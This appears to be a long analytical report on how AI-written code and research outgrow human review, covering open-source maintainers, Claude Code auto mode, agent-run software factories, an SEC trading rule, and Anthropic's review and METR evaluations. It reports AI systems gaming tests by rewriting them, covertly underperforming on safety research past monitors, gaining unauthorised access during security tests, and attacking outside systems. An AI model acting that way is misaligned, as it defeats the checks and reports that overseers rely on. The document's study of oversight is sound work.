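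Ronacher presents a choice between giving up and giving in. Giving up means reducing incoming work to what people can handle. Giving in means letting machines turn customers' complaints into code, letting other machines review it, and having people approve the results the next morning as a formality. He doubts that a machine can replace the human reviewer, because an agent that can spot the faults in a change should have fixed them while writing it. Whatever reaches a person has therefore already passed the best machine review available. The person's contribution is to take responsibility for the result, and Ronacher sees no clear way yet to move that responsibility elsewhere.

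### Turning work away

curl is a free program for transferring data over networks, which many companies build into their products. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, explains why it stopped paying in January 2026 in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In earlier years more than 15% of reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in plausible reports of flaws that AI had made up. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour, so finding one real vulnerability cost at least 30 hours of checking, where 10 had once been enough. Some of these people had only about three hours a week for curl.

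The overload continued after the payments ended. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that false reports have practically disappeared since the spring, but that far more accurate ones now arrive, all of them produced partly with AI. In mid-2025 curl received about two reports a week. In late October 2026 it received about 10 a day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October. Two weeks later, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent curl a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them minor (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). curl had asked to take part in the scanning. Better AI therefore lengthened this queue, because maintainers can simply close a false report but have to assess, fix and document a real flaw.

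In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports except from customers with paid support contracts (*curl summer of bliss*, 2026). The rules of the CVE programme, the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, required curl to respond to some critical reports within 72 hours, but Stenberg told the programme that curl would not. *What the bliss taught us* (2026), his account of the month, reports that maintainers were relieved, returned to neglected code and had no emergencies. No company bought a support contract to cover the gap. Stenberg didn't yet know whether attackers had used the time, though he thought it unlikely.

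The rest did not last, and since 26 October curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess them. More than 90% of past submissions were in those two categories. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers a slightly longer opportunity, but sees no way to avoid it. The project has also limited each contributor to two open pull requests. It kept human checking, but with slower responses and a little less protection for its users.

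Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has invited readers to report errors in his books for more than 50 years. In *Moratorium* (2026), he announced that he would not look at reports submitted after 25 November until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. AI had made his readers so productive that reports came in faster than he could read them, and most of the recent ones repeated errors that others had already found. He insists on verifying every correction himself. No rule makes him wait, so this is a clear case of limited human oversight slowing work by itself. But he has no competitor who will publish a corrected edition first, so he is under less pressure to drop or automate his checks.

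Many smaller projects face the same pressure. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) finds that the number of pull requests maintainers flagged as worthless AI output rose from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days, usually without giving a reason. GitHub now lets projects restrict pull requests to existing collaborators. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that such limits reduce the volume but don't solve the problem of trust. In the xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks, the malicious code came from accounts that the projects already trusted, so a filter that replaces review with reputation would have let it in.

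The work in these projects came from outsiders, who got the credit or the money while the maintainers did the checking, so none of the projects was slowing down its own agents. An AI lab gains from the work its agents produce, so it has much less reason to turn that work away. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes two software projects, tldraw and Flue, that refuse pull requests from outsiders and have the maintainers' own agents write the changes instead. At Vercel, a web-hosting company, one open-source project had almost 800 open pull requests and more than 1,000 open issues by late June. Four weeks after Vercel set its own agents to work on the backlog, they wrote between 25% and 35% of the changes it merged and closed at least 70% of issues. An engineer there says the team has learned how reliable particular agents are at particular kinds of fix, so their work takes less time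 to review than a stranger's.

### Handing the check to a machine

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45% of respondents, and 47% said that their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those same agents had written. Yet 82% said that developers still reviewed most or all AI-written code by hand before merging it. These figures can both be true if AI review usually supplements human review, and they suggest that few of these organisations have dropped the human reviewer.

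It is less clear how closely that reviewer checks the code. When asked how well they understood the AI-written code, 58% of respondents said they grasped its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the wider system. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, says that people skim because they can't read everything line by line and still do the rest of their work. His company profits if customers believe this, but the survey answers are consistent with it. A firm can keep requiring a person to approve every change even as reviewers check the changes less thoroughly.

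The best measurements of this effect come from a different kind of check, the permission requests that Claude Code originally made before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions also began in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active users had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people let the agent run without manual approval more often as they gained experience with it.

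A high approval rate proves little, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and once in each session replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic ran the same commands through its automatic check, a separate AI model that approves or blocks each action. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review.

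| Measure | People approving | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands caught | 13.6% | 89% |
| Caught early in a session | about 17% | about the same throughout |
| Caught after 50 or more requests | about 5% | about the same throughout |
| Flagged real sessions with serious harm that the user had not asked for | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, so they may have been less careful than developers on their own projects. The comparison of real sessions avoids that problem, but users chose which mode to work in, and careful users may have chosen differently from the rest. Anthropic also sells the product. Still, the gap in the experiment is very large, and attention fell over a session as people tired, as Lermen predicted.

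In an earlier test, the automatic check let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted. In most of those cases, it recognised the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the check is a regression for someone who reviews every action carefully and does not replace human review of critical systems. Even so, it has been the default on most paid individual and team plans since August 2026. Among business customers, people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests.

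This example complicates the view that the limit must be imposed, because a company automated a human check and users probably became safer as a result. People were already exercising little judgement in that check. It also covered only whether a command would do obvious damage, which a model can judge far more easily than whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Users still exercised judgement over bigger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for a whole piece of work. A lab with few reviewers might get more from them by asking for their approval less often, on choices of that size.

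### Code that nobody has to read

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building an internal product in which agents wrote every line of code. Lopopolo reports that three engineers, later seven, produced about a million lines in some 1,500 pull requests, in roughly a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Few checks can block a merge because, Lopopolo writes, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". People may review the changes but don't have to. The agents review each other's work, answer comments and often merge their own changes.

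The team averaged about 670 lines per pull request and 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At 400 lines an hour, a fairly brisk pace for careful reading, each engineer would have spent almost six hours a day on review, which explains why the team gave up reading. The rule for when a lab gains by skipping review also depends on the loss from a fault, which was small here because several hundred people inside OpenAI used the product and the agents could repair it quickly. Lopopolo writes that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output, and that nobody yet knows how such a codebase will hold up over several years.

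StrongDM, a security software company, adopted the rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" and another that people must not write it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents learned to cheat. A program that always answers "true" passes a test that expects "true", and an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to suit its code.

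The team's solution was to write scenarios describing what a user should be able to do, often stored where the agents writing the code could not see them. Another AI system estimates what share of runs through these scenarios would satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the agents built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs. Hiding the scenarios answers part of Ronacher's objection, since a reviewer with information the author lacks can catch faults the author could not, but it doesn't help with faults that no scenario covers. McCarthy publishes no defect rates, so the account is better evidence that a company will work this way than that the method is safe.

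Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that such a factory leaves responsibility unclear and that existing regulation is not ready for it. The LeadDev respondents disagreed about who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a machine merges it. Among them, 48% chose the person who requested the change, 14% chose the person who approved it, and more than a third chose neither.

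Advice to programmers has shifted in the same direction. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, told programmers to keep AI on a leash by asking for small changes and checking each one, because a person still has to verify 10,000 lines of code even if AI writes them instantly. By 2026 he was advising them not to be the bottleneck themselves. He now saw slow human checking as a reason to involve people less, rather than a reason to limit the agents. The agents had improved a great deal in between, so the change may have been sensible for ordinary software. But if the advice follows the models' abilities, it will keep loosening as they improve, whether or not people get better at noticing the models' mistakes.

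Organisations sometimes bring review back after failures. The company in the Harvard interviews, for example, tightened its approval rules after outages. CodeRabbit ships most of its low-risk changes without human review, but records the defects each engineer introduces. If engineers ship risky changes without asking for a review, a person has to review their work until their record improves. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

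At OpenAI and StrongDM, by contrast, failures led to more automation. Lopopolo's team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. It then wrote its standards down as rules and set agents to enforce them. People can review most of the resulting clean-up changes in under a minute.

An organisation can only respond to failures it notices. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached customers, while 30% said they tracked how much AI they used. 24% said their organisations measured nothing about code review. Most of these organisations would find it hard to tell whether dropping a check had hurt them, unless the damage was as obvious as an outage.

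### How a rule restored checks in stock trading

The US stock market went through a similar change when trading became too fast for people to follow. Exchanges accept orders only from member brokers, and each order carries the broker's identifier. Under sponsored access, a broker lets a customer use that identifier to send orders straight to the exchange. In "naked" sponsored access, the broker does not check the orders for risk before they reach the market.

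Brokers had a commercial reason to offer this. Skipping the check saved microseconds, which matter to high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms traded enormous volumes, and a broker that insisted on checks risked losing them to one that did not. If a customer's faulty program flooded the market with orders, the broker might be liable for the trades, but the disruption would also hurt other investors.

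The consultancy Aite Group estimated that naked access accounted for 38% of US stock trading by 2009, up from 9% in 2005 (Spicer, 2009, *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading*, Reuters). It put all sponsored access at 50% of trading (The Trade, *Regulatory straightjacket for naked sponsored access*), so about three quarters of sponsored trading went unchecked. High-frequency trading was also growing fast, and some of the rise probably came from that growth rather than from brokers dropping checks on existing customers. Either way, competition didn't stop unchecked orders from growing to more than a third of the market in four years.

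The market made some effort to restrain itself when Nasdaq wrote its own rule on sponsored access, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved in early 2010. The SEC's own proposal went considerably further, according to Cadwalader's *The Securities and Exchange Commission Approves Nasdaq Rule on Sponsored Access* (2010), and the commissioners voted unanimously for it that November (*SEC Adopts New Rule Preventing Unfiltered Market Access*, 2010). Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, had compared unfiltered, or "naked", access to lending your car to a friend without a licence and letting him drive alone (Langton, *SEC bans 'unfiltered' access to markets*, 2010).

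The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to have controls that help stop erroneous orders and keep each customer within a preset credit or capital limit. JD Supra's *SEC adopts new rule* explains that it covers a broker's own trading as well as its customers'. The SEC expected brokers to spend about $100 million to set up the controls and another $100 million a year to run them, according to the law firm Shepherd Smith and Edwards. The checks are software that compares each order with limits that people chose beforehand. Nobody proposed that people should read the orders, so the market kept nearly all of its speed.

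The rule did not prevent every disaster, and Lee had warned in *Land of Sponsored Access* that regulation alone could not remove all the risk. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US stocks, installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. When trading opened, that server ran obsolete code. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made about four million trades and lost more than $460 million, over four times what the SEC expected the whole industry to spend each year on running the controls.

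The SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the first enforcement case under the rule, described two kinds of missing check. Knight had no automatic control to compare the orders leaving its system with those coming in, and its capital limits didn't stop the trading. It also had no procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation, and none did. Knight paid a $12 million penalty. A rule for trading at machine speed therefore still depended on people to check the systems, and on a regulator that could find out afterwards that they hadn't.

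Brokers had their own reasons to check orders, but unchecked trading spread until a rule required all of them to check at once. Careful brokers were then no longer at a disadvantage, because no competitor could attract customers by skipping the check. On this point, the history supports the view that the limit must be imposed.

But an order to buy shares is much easier to check than a research result. It has a price, a quantity and an account with a limit, and a computer can compare these in microseconds. An automatic check of that kind would miss a training change that passes its tests but makes the next model less trustworthy, and a check by a person would take far longer.

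The SEC also had a convenient place to apply its rule. An order for a US-listed stock has to pass through a registered broker to reach an exchange, and the exchange records it. An AI lab's unreviewed code passes through no outside party, and a lab in another country doesn't have to follow an American rule to compete with American labs. Knight's mistake also appeared within minutes as a loss in its own accounts, so both the firm and its regulator knew when to look for the missing check.

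## What have AI labs done as AI-made work outgrew their reviewers?

Anthropic publishes more than other labs about how it uses AI to build AI. In 2026, it shifted most of its code reading to an automated reviewer it had built, because its engineers were merging more code than people could check line by line. The number of people who must approve a change now depends on how risky the change looks. Anthropic has also slowed itself down when no rule required it, though by weeks rather than months.

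### How fast the code grew

Anthropic's figures on AI-written code look like points on one line, but they count different things.

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% written by Claude | May 2026 | Lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
| 90% or more written by Claude | About the same time | All code, including scripts and experiments, by the leadership's estimate |
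| Over 90% written by Claude | September 2026 | Code contributions across the company |
| 8 times the 2024 level | Second quarter of 2026 | Lines merged per engineer per day |
| Over 45 times the 2024 level | Third quarter of 2026 | Code contributed per engineer per day |

Anthropic gave the September and third-quarter figures in a securities filing, which the news site Infobae covered in October 2026. "Contributed" code may include scripts that never reach production, in which case Claude's share has probably risen by less than ten points since May. The May figure was also conservative, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude writes, and some of the remaining lines came from programs that generate code automatically.

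The growth in output is harder to explain as a change of definition. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's monorepo, the codebase that most of the company shares, rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. That is a twelvefold rise in four months, equivalent to a little over sixfold in three. Code per person grew at a similar rate, rising from 8 to 45 times its 2024 level in one quarter, a 5.6-fold increase.

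People can't have read all of this carefully. If Anthropic's engineers used to divide their time as the firms in the Harvard study did, they could have read about one line in 15 at their old pace, even if they had stopped coding to review full-time. Wang calls line-by-line review by people at this speed "incredibly difficult if not impossible".

Some of the new code is work that nobody would have done by hand, and some needs little reading. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years, and could judge the fixes together by the error rate. Other work is harder to follow. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

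Writing code is also only part of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings of AI work by Anthropic's own models, which may be inflated. But inflated ratings could explain the whole rise only if the inflation had grown much larger over those six months.

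### A machine reads first

Human code review at Anthropic was already thin when the company began to automate it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer had tripled in a year, that review had become a bottleneck, and that reviewers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them carefully. Only 16% of pull requests received substantive comments. That share rose to 54% after Anthropic had teams of AI agents look for bugs in nearly every pull request. Some of the extra comments may concern trivial faults, but such a large rise suggests that people had been approving many changes they should have questioned.

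Anthropic also tested the automated reviewer on past code changes. If it had read every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service, before they reached users. Those bugs had all got past whatever checks were in place at the time, so the test shows that the reviewer adds something to human review, but not that it would catch the faults people normally catch, which matters more if it is to replace them. People also wrote the code in that test, whereas Claude now writes most of the code it reviews and may miss the mistakes it tends to make itself.

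By October 2026, a typical change to Claude Code went through several checks. Before the pull request, Claude ran the tests, and a second agent that had not seen the work in progress read the change. Several agents then looked for bugs in parallel, other agents voted on each finding, and a separate pass checked for security flaws. Any unresolved finding blocked the merge. A classifier estimated the risk and decided whether zero, one or two people had to approve the change, although some parts of the code always needed human approval. After the merge, Anthropic's staff used the new version before customers got it, and engineers could quickly switch off a faulty feature.

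The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person in the loop, who can be the author, without any increase in incidents or reverts (changes undone after merging). It tracks and tries to reduce the number of people who approve each change and the time a change waits for a person. This is close to the rule for when a lab gains by skipping review, because the team saves reviewing and waiting time as long as its own losses from faults do not rise.

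So far those losses look modest. Between June and September, merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and that share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%, a small increase for twice the work. But reverts can miss some problems, because engineers can also switch a feature off or repair it in a later change, and neither necessarily counts as a revert.

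A revert requires somebody to notice the fault. Users of a coding tool complain when it breaks, so reverts are a reasonable guide to the quality of Claude Code. They would be a poor guide to the quality of training code, where a change could pass every test and still make the next model slightly less honest. Wang describes a product team, and Anthropic may handle training code differently.

Wang also says that code review has a second job, keeping the team's shared understanding of its code up to date. A machine that finds bugs doesn't do that. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the Claude Code team's statement that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. It also highlights a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of automated review overnight and an automated reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that was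 there before the change, so machine review can evidently create its own backlog.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who writes as paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and reported a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one person's logs, the changes may have been unusually risky, and the second model may have raised false alarms. But even if the true rate were a quarter as high, a lab could catch many more faults by paying for a second model, without using more of its engineers' time.

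Anthropic's experience supports one half of the automatic-limit view. Human review was a real constraint, and the company acknowledged this before anyone forced it to. But it did not run fewer agents, and the number of changes grew twelvefold in four months, which could not have happened if each change had waited for a careful human reader.

OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, report that AI writes most of their new code, but less is public about how they review it. Lopopolo describes an OpenAI team that let agents merge their own changes, but that team was building an internal tool, and OpenAI's researchers may work differently. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's rivals check more or less of their agents' work than Anthropic does.

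### Research sped up less than code

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI had accelerated the company's research. They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

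METR's main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

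METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, which would mean AI raised the pace of progress to about 1.8 times its old level. By Greenblatt's rough rule for the pace of AI research, that speedup would require researchers to be about three times as productive as before, if computing power kept growing at its earlier rate. Anthropic's staff had given a similar estimate in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. The median answer was that the newest model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

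Researchers may have become about three times as productive while engineers contributed 45 times as much code. We would expect such a gap if something other than writing code now limits the pace of progress. Review could explain part of the gap, as could a shortage of chips, wordier code, or the time people need to decide which experiments to run. Anthropic says its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than it has the capacity to pursue, which is a shortage of judgement and resources rather than of code reviewers. METR's estimate can't separate these causes, but it does show that automating review did not speed up progress by anything like 45 times, and that a bottleneck in human review did not stop progress from roughly doubling in speed.

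### Would a lab notice bad work?

A lab that stops reading most of its agents' work relies on other ways to detect bad work, and these had mixed results in 2026. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Somebody had misconfigured the tests, so the models were working under the false premise that they had no internet access. Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what its models did, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access.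 In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth case in that set, which had gone unnoticed since January.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A search of this size was not practical for people, since one person reading a transcript a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 4,000 years to read them all and about 80 years to read the flagged ones. Machine review had failed at first because nobody had pointed the scan at the right transcripts, and the fault was discovered because an outside evaluator had asked to see the logs.

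The most prominent failure of the year was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which METR investigated. A large group of AI agents attacked outside systems unrelated to their task. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is one of two reasons he gives for starting to argue for slower development, and he thinks every frontier lab should act as if it had happened to them. So labs do respond to failures that are public and embarrassing, but worse work on a safety project is neither public nor embarrassing.

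Outsiders have asked whether Anthropic would detect a more serious problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also tend to misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

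Anthropic published its next risk report in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the claim that, as of July, misalignment in Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

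This was a fairly light review. It relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto its publication, though the company removed nothing and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. The finding still matters for oversight because, if the models were safe in July because they were not capable enough to do great harm, the safety margin shrinks with every new model, and faster when research speeds up.

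A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also concluded that the July models posed a low risk from automated research but had plausibly already crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A lab that recognises such a threshold late also starts late on any precautions the warning was meant to trigger.

The public version of the August report was also less informative than the private one. It said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic had added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Both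 versions were defensible, since Anthropic thought its central estimate more likely too high than too low, but the public one would have given readers a calmer picture.

### Letting evaluators in

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check that a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals, and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

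Greater access helped METR reach a conclusion that would have been hard to reach from the published report. In May its reviewers had criticised a weak survey. By the autumn they could spend eleven weeks inside the company, look at internal data and make their own estimate. They found that models had plausibly passed a threshold.

But the public saw less of the evidence than the evaluators did. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stresses that the report came out shortly before Anthropic's share sale,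 when a finding of rapid progress could help the company, and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

The redactions may have been made in good faith. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it would help rivals move faster. Competition makes outside review desirable, but it also gives a lab a respectable reason to hide what outside reviewers find.

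Evaluators are short of oversight capacity too. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, while by September the company was merging more than 30,000 changes a day. A team of that size can't make up for the lab's shortage of reviewers, but it can examine summaries, question researchers, sample the logs and confirm that a lab has kept a simple promise, such as not starting a training run before a certain date.

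### The delays Anthropic chose

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several limits that Anthropic had placed on itself, none of them required by law. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it needed to. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

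Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research that aims to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

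The limits apply to different parts of the process, and each leaves other work free to continue.

| Limit | What has to wait | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | The next large training run | Smaller experiments |
| Pause on general release | Public access to new advanced models | Use of those models inside the company |
| 14-day waiting period | Capability research with the newest model | Safety research with it, and capability research with older models |

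Of the three, only the waiting period directly interrupts recursive self-improvement, because a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it for research.

The pretraining delay sets Anthropic back more. Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot in a race in which American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up half of its lead. Anthropic says its smaller-scale research, which is continuing, will recover some of the delay, though far from all of it.

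While its next model was delayed, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they came from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and inference (running finished models). The company's tasks for the period include repairing security flaws, cleaning up training data and setting up tightly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic thus increased its oversight capacity while reducing the work that needs oversight, which is roughly what one would expect on the automatic-limit view.

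The reason for the delay fits that view less well. Anthropic stopped because its managers thought the safety work should be further along, not because unchecked work had spoiled its experiments or because it couldn't train the model. Other managers, or the same ones under more pressure, could have decided otherwise. Anthropic had already reversed one such decision when it dropped an earlier pledge to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

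Lab staff seem less confident than their managers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

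OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days later, it announced that it was doing so. The Axios report describes employees' beliefs, not test results, but these employees see internal models that outsiders don't, and they have little to gain from saying that their own products are unsafe.

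### Does it help if one lab slows down?

Amodei defends acting alone with what he calls the race to the top, in which one company shows that a careful practice is possible and others come under pressure to copy it. He says that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Other companies can also adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

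This is Amodei's account of his own strategy. The mechanism is plausible for practices that job candidates can see, such as publishing a risk report or delaying a launch. It is weaker for reading code, since no candidate knows how much code a rival's engineers leave unread. Embedded evaluators could make such practices visible, but only at companies that let them in.

Amodei also acknowledges that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, because it has more influence over the others, but that a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the approach, and one of his examples is that the company held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold stands that required some sacrifice and with a relatively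 strong safety culture, which he still considers inadequate.

Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), where he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, which he already considered too fast because the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he thinks 85 km/h would be a better comparison. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that its makers can no longer stop, in which case six 14-day waits would postpone that point by 84 days. Even this assumes that nothing useful to the next model happens during the waits, and Anthropic's description of its research suggests that plenty would.

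The 14-day wait also looks small against Amodei's stated purpose. He argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that labs used the time for safety work. At 14 days per frontier model, it would take 26 models to add up to a year. He calls the wait a first small step and says that even a short delay gives researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to the next one. Two weeks might well be enough to find an obvious defect, but it is unlikely to be enough to find a subtle one, if the January incident, which went unnoticed for seven months, is any guide.

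Häggström mainly objects that Amodei supports a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it unless OpenAI and other competitors have to do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He sides with those who want the labs, or individual employees, to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and Mowshowitz and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin have defended it in replies to him.

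Anthropic says a pause by one lab alone would change which lab leads but achieve little else, and wouldn't start the wider public deliberation that a real slowdown needs. The company also fears that a slowdown might let the least cautious developers catch up.

The disagreement depends partly on how close the rivals are. If they are only a few months behind, a lab that stops for good delays the frontier by a few months at most, unless its example persuades others to stop. Stopping would matter more if the lab were far ahead, or if the announcement changed what governments and competitors did. Supporters of SURA are relying on the announcement to have that effect, and Amodei claims the same kind of influence for the race to the top. Both sides therefore expect Anthropic's example to matter, but they disagree about whether it sets a stronger one by leading carefully or by stopping.

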